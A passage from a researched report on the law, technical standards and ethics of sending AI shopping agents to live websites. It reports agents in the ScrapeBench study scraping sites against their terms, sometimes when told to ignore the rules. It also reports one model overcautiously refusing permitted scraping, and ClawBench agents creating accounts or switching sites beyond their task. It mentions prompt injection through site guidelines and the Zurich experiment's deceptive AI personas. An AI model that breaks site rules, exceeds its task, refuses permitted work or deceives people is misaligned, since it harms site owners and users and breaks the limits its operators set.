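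That last difference worried EFF after Chesney's March ruling. Researchers who study housing offers, for instance, may create accounts with different race, gender or language settings. EFF argued that under her reasoning, a company could make this a crime just by sending a letter. The August decision removed the injunction but did not overrule *Power Ventures*, so the concern remains for researchers who log in themselves.

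Some of this research is valuable, such as ProPublica's 2016 investigation of Amazon's shopping algorithm, which EFF's brief cites. The case for an exception is weaker when a company sends simulated shoppers to a competitor's site to improve its own product. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress protect public-interest research that respects privacy.

### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old legal claim against someone who interferes with another's movable property, or chattels. Since the 1990s, companies have used it against unwanted traffic to their servers. The claim requires harm, and courts have disagreed about how much. It doesn't depend on a contract or on the CFAA's definition of access.

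In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California required very little harm to support a trespass claim. Bidder's Edge collected listings from many auction sites so that people could search them together. Its program sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, which eBay put at 1% to 2% of the requests it received. eBay asked it to stop and blocked its network addresses, but Bidder's Edge continued from other addresses.

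The judge issued a preliminary injunction against Bidder's Edge, although its program had not noticeably slowed eBay's site. He reasoned that the company was using capacity that belonged to eBay, and that allowing this would encourage others to do the same until eBay's customers had trouble using the site. The second argument is plausible, but it makes one company responsible for traffic that others might send later.

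Three years later, California's highest court set a stricter standard in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees. The court rejected Intel's claim by four votes to three because the emails had neither damaged its computers nor impaired their functioning. It did not count the time employees spent reading and discussing the messages as harm to the computers. The majority read *eBay* as a case about a threat to the system's performance, so an owner can still sue before a system crashes.

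Based on the load estimates for agents, the two cases could apply very differently. A thousand agents taking 6,300 actions in total, as on Amazon, would send about 19,000 dynamic requests at three per action. That is less than a fifth of what Bidder's Edge sent eBay in one day, and Amazon is far larger than eBay was in 2000. It would be very hard to show that this load impaired Amazon's systems.

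A small shop would have a better claim. Sixteen agents running around the clock at the same pace would send about 415,000 dynamic requests a day, four times as many as Bidder's Edge. In the earlier example, they would make up 12% of the shop's load and cause no noticeable delay, but fifty agents could overload it, which should be enough for a claim even under *Hamidi*.

Trespass to chattels is a poor fit for distorted data. If agents distorted a shop's conversion rate, the shop would struggle under *Hamidi* to show harm to its servers, because they still worked properly. It might argue that false clicks had impaired its recommendation system, but that would stretch a claim meant for physical property. Many of the harms agents can cause sellers and advertisers therefore fall outside both trespass law and the CFAA.

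Goldman argues that site owners need a legal way to stop hostile traffic but will also use it against visitors who do no harm, and he sees no easy answer. Requiring evidence of impaired performance, as *Hamidi* does, seems a reasonable compromise for traffic load, but it does little for a shop whose main problem is false data.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to gain access to a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorized. Prosecutors don't have to prove a minimum loss, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The Act doesn't specify whether a website's terms can make access unauthorized. If they can, a researcher who had received a letter from the shop objecting to the access would find it hard to deny knowing that it was unauthorized.

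A separate offense covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, including reckless ones. In 2006, the High Court heard the case of a teenager who had sent about five million emails to his former employer. It held that the owner of an email server consents to ordinary messages but not to a flood meant to disrupt the system. The same reasoning could apply to a shop that receives far more agents than it can handle.

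A 2013 directive sets a common minimum for EU countries' computer-crime laws. Countries must punish intentional access without right, at least where the offender gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. Opening public product pages is unlikely to meet that description, but getting around a block might.

EU law also protects databases, which US law mostly doesn't. A company that has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database has the right to stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Repeatedly taking small parts can also infringe this right. In 2021, the EU's highest court added that the extraction must threaten the company's ability to recover its investment. An agent that looks at listings for a few speakers is very unlikely to pose such a threat, but a study that copied most of a shop's catalog could. Britain has kept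 a similar right since leaving the EU.

European researchers have some protection that American ones lack. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets universities and other research organizations copy material they can lawfully access in order to analyze it by computer for scientific research, even if a site's terms forbid it. Companies may do so too, unless the site has reserved its rights.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including Amazon's store, to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studies of certain risks to society, such as the spread of illegal products. This right of access does not cover sending in simulated shoppers that fill carts or place orders.

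## How agents identify themselves and sites state permission

Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so most sites instead look for ways to identify their visitors and publish files that list what automated visitors may do.

### Robots.txt

Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his own website, according to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. A site owner puts a plain text file with this name at the top level of the site, and a crawler should read it before fetching other pages. A shop's file might look like this:

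```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
Disallow: /checkout
Allow: /search/help

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk covers every crawler that the file doesn't name. Those crawlers should stay away from search results and checkout pages, but they may open the search help page because the longest matching rule applies. ExampleBot follows only the group that names it, so it should stay away from the whole site.

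*Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, turned these conventions into a proposed internet standard in 2022. Under it, a crawler may fetch anything if a site has no robots.txt file, but must assume that everything is off limits if a server error prevents it from reading the file.

The standard is about crawlers, and its rules cover only which addresses they may fetch. A shop can use it to tell crawlers not to fetch its search pages, but not to limit them to ten searches an hour or to require a customer's approval before a purchase. According to the standard, these rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a shop that needs to keep visitors out has to use a password or another barrier.

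*State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, found that only 1.8% of top sites explicitly allowed AI crawlers in the file, while 12.7% banned them by name and 27.2% banned all bots. Almost a quarter of sites had no file. The general bans matter most for simulated shoppers, because a site owner is unlikely to know about a research team's agent and ban it by name.

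### Do AI visitors obey it?

Many AI bots fetch pages that a site's robots.txt file disallows. TollBit, which sells websites tools for charging AI bots, reported in *State of the AI Bots* (2025) that these fetches made up about 13% of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that TollBit's figure had reached 30% by the fourth quarter.

TollBit's latest figures list page fetchers separately. These programs load a page because someone asked a chatbot a question. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed pages, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, did so on nearly half of the European sites that had banned it by name. It broke the rules on more sites than any other fetcher, partly because more sites ban it. A newer program can have no violations because nobody has written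 a rule for it.

AI companies disagree about whether the file applies when a person requested the page. OpenAI, Perplexity and Google say it may not, or generally doesn't, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. The argument for an exception is reasonable for a customer who wants to see one product page, but much weaker for a thousand simulated shoppers, since nobody is waiting to read the pages they open.

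In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested how agents respond to sites' rules. They told agents running on six language models to scrape the home pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. Each agent had only a page-fetching tool, which it could use up to five times. The researchers varied how much they told the agents about the rules. The table shows how often agents complied by not fetching any of the site's ordinary pages.

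| Model | Rules not mentioned | Links to the rules | Full text and a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

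Reading the rules didn't make agents follow them. With the links in its instructions, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, yet it usually went on to scrape the site. Claude's near-perfect score in the last column overstates how well it followed the rules, because under that column's instruction it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that had no ban. The word "ignore" in the instruction seems to have made Claude refuse regardless of a site's rules.

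About 63% of the sites in this test prohibited scraping only in their terms of service, not in robots.txt. Agents that gave a reason for breaking the rules usually said that robots.txt allowed the visit, and they disregarded the terms. Imperial and colleagues also counted a robots.txt file as a ban if it named an AI crawler such as ClaudeBot. Under the standard, a rule for ClaudeBot doesn't apply to a program with a different name, so some of the visits counted as violations may not have broken the file's rules.

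People weren't very good at the task either. Without any reminder of the rules, human participants declined to scrape 49% of the sites that prohibited it and 39% of those that didn't. An operator can instead program an agent's browser to check robots.txt before loading each page, which is more reliable than trusting the model to interpret the file correctly.

### Names that anyone can use

Robots.txt rules apply to visitors by name, and each visitor chooses its own name. The name is usually part of the user agent string sent with each request, and Amazon requires agents to identify themselves in that string. A shop can then search its logs for visits by any agent that identifies itself accurately.

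Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that any program can easily send a false name, and that even honest agents have a reason to look like ordinary browsers. Some pages display properly only for browsers they recognize, so an agent that uses Chromium may need to identify itself as Chromium.

Network addresses are harder to fake, but many operators rent computers from cloud companies, so an address may identify the cloud company instead of the operator. An operator can buy a dedicated block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner.

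### Signed requests

Web Bot Auth, a system proposed by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, replaces the unverified name with a digital signature. The proposal is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, so the details may still change.

It relies on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The private key creates signatures, and the public key checks them. A signed visit works like this:

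1. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on a website it controls.
2. Before each request, the agent's software chooses which parts to sign. They must include the shop's domain or the full address of the page.
3. The software signs those parts and adds three headers to the request: the directory's address, a list of what it signed, and the signature.
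4. The shop, or a security company that handles its traffic, gets the public key from the directory or uses a saved copy.
5. It checks the signature against the request it received. The check fails if someone has changed a signed part or used a different private key.
6. If the check succeeds, the shop decides whether to admit, limit or block the agent.

A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, shows how the shop can check a signature without knowing the private key. Suppose the software converts the signed parts of the request into the number 4. The private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 33:

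signing: 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

checking: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

The agent sends 16 as its signature. The shop converts this back to 4, which matches the request. If someone had altered the request so that it converted to 5, the numbers would not match. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real RSA keys have hundreds of digits.

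A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that directory signed the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to use the site. TinyFish, a technology company, says the system replaces guesswork with calculation but not with judgment. An operator with a bad record can also abandon one directory and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the system for honest operators who want sites to recognize them.

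Someone who copied a signed request might be able to send it again before the signature expired. Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, shared Jonathan Hoyland's concern that the signatures might not be secure enough, and proposed tying each one to the encrypted connection that carries it.

A shop can't tell from a signature alone why an agent is visiting. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a public "card" on which an operator states its identity, purpose and how many requests to expect. Guerreiro and Meunier work at Cloudflare, and Kirazci works at Amazon. A research team could use the card to declare that its agents are simulated shoppers, and the shop could then leave their sessions out of its statistics.

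### Rules for clicks, searches and checkout

A shop that knows who is visiting still needs a way to state what the visitor may do. In January 2026, Marro and colleagues proposed a file for this called agent-permissions.json. Like robots.txt, it sits at a fixed place on the site, but a page can also link to a separate version with its own rules.

The file can contain two kinds of rule. Resource rules apply to particular parts of a page, such as a button or form, and can set rate limits or require a person's confirmation. Action guidelines are written instructions that cover behavior that isn't tied to one part of the page, such as "do not send direct messages to users". The file can also point agents to an official interface for programs, which Marro and colleagues consider nearly always better than clicking through pages.

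Suppose a shop wants to allow ten searches an hour and no checkout. The main part of its file could look like this:

```
"resource_rules": [
  {
    "verb": "submit_form",
    "selector": "#search",
    "allowed": true,
    "modifiers": {
      "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
    }
  },
  {
    "verb": "click_element",
    "selector": "#checkout",
    "allowed": false
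  }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  {
    "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Start checkout or place an order by any route."
  }
]
```

The selectors "#search" and "#checkout" identify the search form and the checkout button in the page's code. The software that controls the agent's browser reads the file and checks each action before carrying it out. If the agent tries an eleventh search within an hour, the software blocks it before any request reaches the shop's server. It blocks clicks on the checkout button in the same way, whatever the language model decides.

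The guideline is there because the second rule covers only the button, and an agent might open the checkout page's address directly. The guideline forbids that too, but it works only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it, which the *ScrapeBench* results suggest is far from certain.

The example also doesn't specify whether the limit of ten searches an hour applies to each agent or to a whole research team. If it applied to the team, Lu and colleagues' thousand agents would have needed almost six days to make their total of about 1,425 searches. If it applied to each agent, they could send up to 10,000 searches an hour. A team that respects the purpose of the rule would choose the stricter reading or ask the shop.

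If the shop wanted to accept orders from delegated agents, it could let them use the checkout button only when a person confirms each click. That would suit a customer buying a speaker but make little sense for a simulated shopper, because the only person available to confirm is a researcher who doesn't want to buy one.

Marro and colleagues have written a software library that enforces the resource rules and a tool that generates the file from plain-language instructions. They acknowledge that nothing forces an agent to read the file, and that it can't align the interests of sites and agents, so it only helps those that already want to cooperate. A malicious site could also use the file's written guidelines for prompt injection, so agents should treat them with the same caution as any other text on a web page.

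They expect online shops to find the file attractive because shops earn money from sales, unlike news sites that depend on people seeing advertisements. This is plausible for a small shop but less convincing for a marketplace like Amazon, which also earns a lot from advertising.

### Official interfaces for buying

Several companies now offer agents a way to buy without using web pages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol lets an agent discover and use functions that a company provides, which could include a shop's product search. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets one company's agent pass work to another's. Marro and colleagues note that both can be combined with payment systems, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Coinbase's x402.

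Google announced its payments protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses signed records, called mandates, to show what a customer authorized an agent to buy. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month, starting with purchases from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. In October, Visa followed with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth and helps shops tell approved shopping agents from other bots. In January 2026, Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol, which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart. This protocol covers the whole purchase, from finding a product to support after the sale.

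None of these systems appears to have a category for simulated shoppers. They are designed for a real customer who wants to buy something, and a mandate would be meaningless without one. Developers can usually make pretend purchases in a payment company's test system, but this checks whether the software works, not how people shop. Shopify's SimGym comes closest to accommodating simulated shoppers, but it admits only Shopify's own.

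An official interface would also be unsuitable for many studies. An agent could use it to find speakers under $40, but wouldn't see the filter panel, the photographs or the "best seller" label. A team comparing two page designs has to send its agents to the page.

### Why operators hesitate to identify their agents

Shops have good reasons to want agents to identify themselves, because they can then limit an agent's searches, keep its clicks out of their recommendation data and contact its operator if something goes wrong. Amazon's complaint that Muse browsed without identifying itself is therefore reasonable, whether or not the block that followed was justified. Even Marro and Torr, who want agents to open up closed platforms, accept that unrestricted AI traffic can raise a platform's costs and reduce its advertising revenue. They think agents should respect the same rate limits and fees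 as human developers.

An agent that identifies itself is the easiest to block. Perplexity declined to use a name that Ropes & Gray says would have let Amazon block its agent. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on websites that newly join its network. Cloudflare counts Claude or Gemini operating a Chrome browser for someone as agents. It argues that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare's network, so this default could eventually affect a large part of the web.

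A platform could also use identification to block a rival's agent, even one that followed every rule. Marro and colleagues' approach would be fairer, because a site would judge an agent by whether it followed the published rules. The site would need to recognize the agent across visits to count its searches, and a signature would make this possible.

Researchers also worry that a shop might show their agents a different page. Marro and Torr note that Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth tool already leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages of nonsensical content. In 2017, the New York Times revealed that Uber had similarly deceived officials who were investigating its service, using a tool called Greyball to identify them and show them a version of the app with cars that didn't exist.

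A shop might have legitimate reasons to send agents a simpler page without advertisements, such as saving computing power and protecting its advertisers. But this would spoil a study of how sponsored listings affect choices, because the researcher would be studying a page that customers never see.

A site owner who wants to know which of two designs sells more has no reason to skew the test, so the agents can identify themselves without affecting the results. But if an outside team is checking whether a marketplace ranks its own products first, the marketplace can show agents that identify themselves a fairer ranking than it shows customers. If the agents don't identify themselves, the marketplace can't easily remove their visits from its data, and sellers may have to pay for their clicks.

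Neither shops nor researchers can rely on bot detection to settle whether an agent has permission. Wang and colleagues' tests showed that standard detection can miss most agents, and stricter filters risk turning away real customers. Researchers can't assume their agents went unnoticed just because a shop hasn't blocked them. A shop that blocks every agent that identifies itself would mainly keep out the cooperative ones and give their operators a reason to stop cooperating.

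## Ways to run these studies with less harm

An agent can do less harm on a live site when less of its session reaches the site. Researchers have found four ways to keep some or all of a session off the site, but each makes the study less realistic.

| Design | What reaches the live site | What the study loses |
|---|---|---|
| Block the final request | Everything except the order or form | The confirmation page and whatever follows it |
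| Copy the website | Nothing, once the copy exists | Real stock, personalization and much of the clutter |
| Alter the page in the agent's browser | Every page load and click, unless the page is a copy | The shop's own response to the change |
| Question a language model without a website | Nothing | Searching, browsing and any faults in the page |

### Blocking the final request

ClawBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, such as buying skincare products or requesting insurance quotes. Most would normally end in an order, a booking or an application. The researchers prevent this with final-request interception, which blocks the one network request that would commit the order or form:

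1. A person completes the task in a recorded browser and identifies the request that would commit it. The team notes the request's address, its type and the fields it must contain.
2. The agent starts with a fresh browser profile. It receives an invented person's details, a disposable email address and a fake credit card.
3. While the agent works, software attached to the browser compares each outgoing request with the team's rule.
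4. If a request matches, the software saves a copy and blocks the original, so the site never receives it.
5. A language model compares the agent's recording and saved request with the person's, and decides whether the agent did the task correctly.

In a test, the software blocked the final request in all 153 human runs and didn't interfere with ordinary navigation. But the rules came from those same runs, and an agent may take a different route to the checkout. Software that fails about 2% of the time would also have roughly a 5% chance of blocking all 153 requests. In a study that repeats one task, a faulty rule could let every agent's order through.

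All requests before the final one still reach the site. Sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 710 network requests, close to the 777 in human sessions. Zhang and colleagues also examined 177,687 other requests of the types that can change data on a server. About 57% of these, or roughly 83 per session, went to outside tracking and advertising services, so a false record of an abandoned purchase could spread beyond the shop.

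Some of the earlier steps have lasting effects. One agent created an account on the scheduling site Doodle before the software blocked its final request. Another reached a page of quotes on the car insurance site Insurify, which suggests that the site had received at least some of the invented driver's details. Agents also switched websites when they got stuck. Some that were told to order from Uber Eats went to DoorDash or SkipTheDishes instead, where a rule written for Uber Eats wouldn't match an order.

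In the task file that Zhang and colleagues published, the Uber Eats rule contains a placeholder that matches no request. According to their guide, the software stops the order, but with this rule the main remaining safeguard seems to be the fake credit card.

Zhang and colleagues say the benchmark isn't meant for getting around anti-bot systems, but they instruct the judging model to fail any agent that encounters a CAPTCHA and can't solve it.

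In the April 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks (33.3%), followed by Qwen 3.5 (26.1%). With different software connecting the model to the browser, Sonnet 4.6 later completed 56.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.4%. Zhang and colleagues have since added 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms. By late May, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the final request in 54.6% of these, but under the strictest scoring its request was correct in only 24.6%. Newer models would probably do better.

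The block on orders matters more as agents improve. Only 9.1% of sessions in the April results triggered it, so a faulty rule would have let few orders through. If the rule failed with an agent that reaches the final step more than half the time, the agent could place over 500 orders in a thousand sessions.

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that ends some live-site sessions early. When the agent asks a simulated user for information, a language model first checks the question. If it concerns signing up, logging in, checking out or messaging someone, the system stops the session. This should avoid many half-finished checkouts, but an agent that filled in a form without asking could get past the check. The researchers also forbid the agent to take irreversible actions on live sites. They built six imitation websites for tasks that require a login or a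 real commitment.

### Copies of websites

An agent can place an order on a copied site without affecting any seller. WebArena, the best-known collection of such sites, has 812 tasks and includes a shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing service. A later benchmark, REAL, imitates 11 popular websites, including Amazon and DoorDash. Researchers can check a copy's database to see whether the agent ordered the right product, then reset the copy after each session.

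Copies also stay the same, which makes results easier to repeat. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half the tasks in Mind2Web, a benchmark based on real sites, went out of date within two years. *SynthAgent* (2025) lists other drawbacks of live sites, such as CAPTCHAs, security systems that react to frequent automated visits, and copyright and privacy limits on sharing the data.

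The usual objection to copies is that they are too tidy. Yuan and colleagues argue that when a site has no pop-ups, cookie notices or network delays, agents look more reliable than they are. Their system generates websites and then adds these.

Building a copy of a website is now cheap. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that rebuilt sites from screenshots in an average of 83.5 minutes and for $3.60 per site. Human testers rated the copies 4.7 out of 5 for appearance, but search worked in only 81% of their checks and filters in 88%. Such faults would ruin a study of a filter panel. The method also failed for 39 of 136 sites.

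Chae and colleagues then trained two small models on 97 of the copies and tested them on 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark of live sites. They kept the test sites out of the training and dropped tasks on sites that blocked agents. One model's success rate rose from 13.2% to 20.5%, and the other's from 11.4% to 24.6%, so some skills transfer to real sites. But both models failed more than three-quarters of the tasks after training, and neither got above 5% on WebArena's shop. In a similar experiment, *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found the largest gains on tests that resembled the training sites.

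These experiments measured whether an agent can complete a task. For simulated shoppers, it matters more whether an agent makes the same choices on a copy as on the real site. None of them sent the same simulated shoppers to both a shop and its copy to compare what they bought.

The compromise in *Weblica* (2026) is partly to store real pages and reuse them. This preserves a page's original design without a new visit for every session, but a stored page can't show results for a search that nobody made during the recording. Copying can also infringe the site owner's rights, and Chae and colleagues recommend copying only sites whose owners have given permission.

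### Altering the page in the agent's browser

A team can compare two designs without having the shop build both. ABxLab, the software behind the experiments by Cherep and colleagues, changes a page after it leaves the server and before the language model receives it, so customers never see the altered version. It can, for example, add a sales message to a listing or make two prices equal.

Cherep and colleagues designed ABxLab to work with any website, but they ran their experiments on WebArena's copied shop, which spared a real shop a lot of false data. The main experiment tested each of 17 models on 1,500 combinations of products and messages, for a total of 25,500 trials. Each trial involved two product pages and normally ended when the agent put a product in the cart. On a live shop, these trials could have produced about 51,000 product views and up to 25,500 additions to carts.

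But the experiment used only 50 pairs of products, so a team that needed pages from a live shop could load each of the 100 pages once, save them and run every trial on the saved copies.

This works well for changes to wording or layout. Testing a new way of ranking search results is harder, because the software would have to imitate part of the shop's server. On a live site, an altered price would also normally change back at checkout.

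### Simulating customers without a website

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), the Amazon researchers Hut and Masoero tried to predict the results of 67 past A/B tests from a large online shopping service. The tests had compared versions of marketing material, such as banners, by the share of customers who clicked. For each test, they gave a language model the profiles of 1,000 customers who had taken part. The model read a description of each version and answered whether each customer would click.

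The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of the tests. Hut and Masoero also calculated sign overlap, which takes account of uncertainty. If *p* is the probability that the new version is better according to the simulation, and *q* is the same probability according to the real test, then:

sign overlap = average of 1 − |p − q|

For example, if the simulation gives 60% and the real test gives 90%, the overlap for that test is 0.7. The average over all 67 tests was also 0.70, compared with 0.50 for random guesses.

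The simulation was much less useful for deciding what to launch. Hut and Masoero launched the new version if the probability was above 66%, rejected it if the probability was below 33%, and treated anything in between as inconclusive. The simulated and real decisions agreed in 41% of the tests, compared with 33% expected by chance. The standard error was 6 percentage points, so the simulation may have done no better than chance.

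The simulated customers overreacted to differences between the versions. To correct this, the researchers had the model predict clicks that real customers had made before each test, compared its predictions with the actual clicks, and used the comparison to calibrate the simulated test. On 16 of the tests, this made the typical error about nine times smaller (about 77 times smaller in squared error), after allowing for noise in the real measurements.

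Calibration doesn't necessarily help to pick the better version, though. Suppose 30% of simulated customers click the new banner and 24% click the old one, a difference of 6 percentage points. If past data show that real customers click 8% of the time when the simulation predicts a click and 3% of the time when it doesn't, the corrected difference is 6 × (0.08 − 0.03) = 0.3 points. That is more realistic, but the new banner is still ahead. With yes-or-no answers, this kind of correction shrinks the difference without changing its direction, so it can't fix a prediction that has the wrong version ahead.

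This design puts no load on a live site, and a shop could use it to discard weak ideas before a real test. But the simulated customers never open a page, so the method can't detect problems such as confusing menus or buttons that are easy to miss. It also relies on detailed records of real customers, which raise privacy questions that invented personas avoid.

### Why ethics boards may not review these studies

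US rules for federally funded research define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, through contact with that person or from identifiable private records. A study of how an agent shops collects information about software, so it usually falls outside this definition. A seller who pays for agents' ad clicks isn't a subject either, because the researchers aren't studying the seller. Princeton's ethics board reasoned similarly about the emails that alarmed website owners.

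Cherep and colleagues' study illustrates the gap. They report an ethics exemption for the part with human participants, but the agent trials involved no human subjects. These trials were harmless because they ran on a copied shop. On a live shop they could have affected many sellers, who would still not have counted as human subjects.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, suits such research better. It applies three principles from medical and behavioral research to computer research: respect for persons, weighing benefits against harms, and distributing both fairly. It adds a fourth, respect for the law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results. Under these principles, researchers should consider everyone their work may affect, not only its subjects. In studies that use simulated shoppers, that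 includes sellers, advertisers, real customers and the shop's staff.

Some conferences have similar requirements. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, required papers for its 2026 edition to include an ethics appendix that considered the effects on each group involved. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that covers possible harm to society, ethics approval for research on people, and the terms of service of any site they scraped. Reviewers can reject a paper, but they see these answers only after the agents have finished running, which is too late to prevent harm.

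### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Advance review doesn't always prevent harm either. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counselor. For others, a second model first used the recipient's earlier posts to guess details such as age, gender and politics. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content, but the researchers told the moderators only after they had collected their data.

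A university ethics committee had warned that the project was exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action when the experiment became public in April 2025, and the team decided not to publish its results.

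A simulated shopper that only browses is much less intrusive than the Zurich experiment, because it doesn't try to change anyone's mind. One that writes a review or bargains with a seller comes closer to that experiment, since a real person reads the message and believes a customer wrote it. Breaking a site's terms may not be a crime, as the judge held in *Sandvig v. Barr*, but researchers who do it can still mistreat people and have to abandon the study.

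### A protocol for 1,000 simulated shoppers

Suppose a team wants to compare two filter panels at the small shop from the earlier load example, which can handle 50 dynamic requests a second. It plans to send 500 agents to each version. The team should first run a pilot on a copy to find endless loops and test its blocking rules. It could then run the live study as follows:

1. Get the owner's written consent to the dates, the number of sessions and the actions the agents may take. If independent sellers use the site, ask the owner to inform them, and keep the agents away from sponsored listings. The Menlo Report's concern for everyone affected supports this, because the owner can't consent to a cost that falls on someone else.

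2. Run the agents at night and limit how many are active at once. If people send 10 dynamic requests a second at that hour, the load formula allows 12 agents before the average delay grows by 10%, assuming each acts every ten seconds and causes three requests. With a limit of 20 actions each, all 1,000 would finish in under five hours. Zhang and colleagues also advise against high-volume automated traffic.

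3. Label every request with a signature and a code for the study. The owner can then keep the agents out of other A/B tests and stop their carts from reserving stock. The label is necessary because standard filters often miss agents.

4. Allow only the requests the study needs, such as product pages, searches, filters and cart changes at this shop. Block everything else, including sign-ups, messages, outside trackers and other websites. ClawBench's agents show why a rule for one final request isn't enough, as some of them created accounts or moved to another site. The shop should also reject any order that carries the study's label, so that one faulty rule can't cause a sale. A fake credit card is a poor substitute, because some shops hold the stock before the payment fails.

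5. Remove the sessions from the shop's customer data before anyone uses it for statistics or recommendations. The team gives the owner a list of session codes, and the owner moves the matching records to a separate file. If the team ran 1,000 sessions and the owner finds 970, another 30 may still be mixed in with the customers'. Google Cloud's advice to leave synthetic data out of its recommendation models supports this step, as does Shopify's recommendation to separate simulated traffic from real visits.

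6. Agree on a stop rule before the first session. For example, the software could halt every agent if pages take 20% longer than usual for five minutes, or as soon as a single order, message or new account gets through. One such failure is enough because all the agents share the same rules. The owner should also be able to stop the study without waiting for the team to answer the phone.

7. Report any accident to the owner and the affected sellers within days, and pay for losses. Google's 60-day limit on investigating advertising clicks is one reason to be quick. The paper itself should state who gave permission, how many sessions and requests reached the site, and what went wrong. The Menlo Report's call for openness and accountability supports this, and the Zurich experiment shows that telling people afterwards is no substitute for asking first.

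The team might get more precise results without many more visits by sending each agent to both versions, in random order and with no memory of the first visit. When Hut and Masoero showed both versions to each simulated customer, the standard error fell by a factor of about 2.4. Separate groups would need nearly 5.8 (2.4²) times as many agents to match that precision. Even with two visits per agent, the total number of visits needed for a given precision falls by about two-thirds. The saving could be smaller on a live shop, because a whole browsing session varies more than a single answer.

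An outside team that suspects a marketplace of favoring its own products can't follow the whole protocol, since it can't safely ask permission or label its agents. It can still ask an ethics board or independent experts to weigh the likely harm in advance, and it can disclose its visits once it has the data. It has little need for agents that fill carts or click on advertisements, since the order of search results is public.
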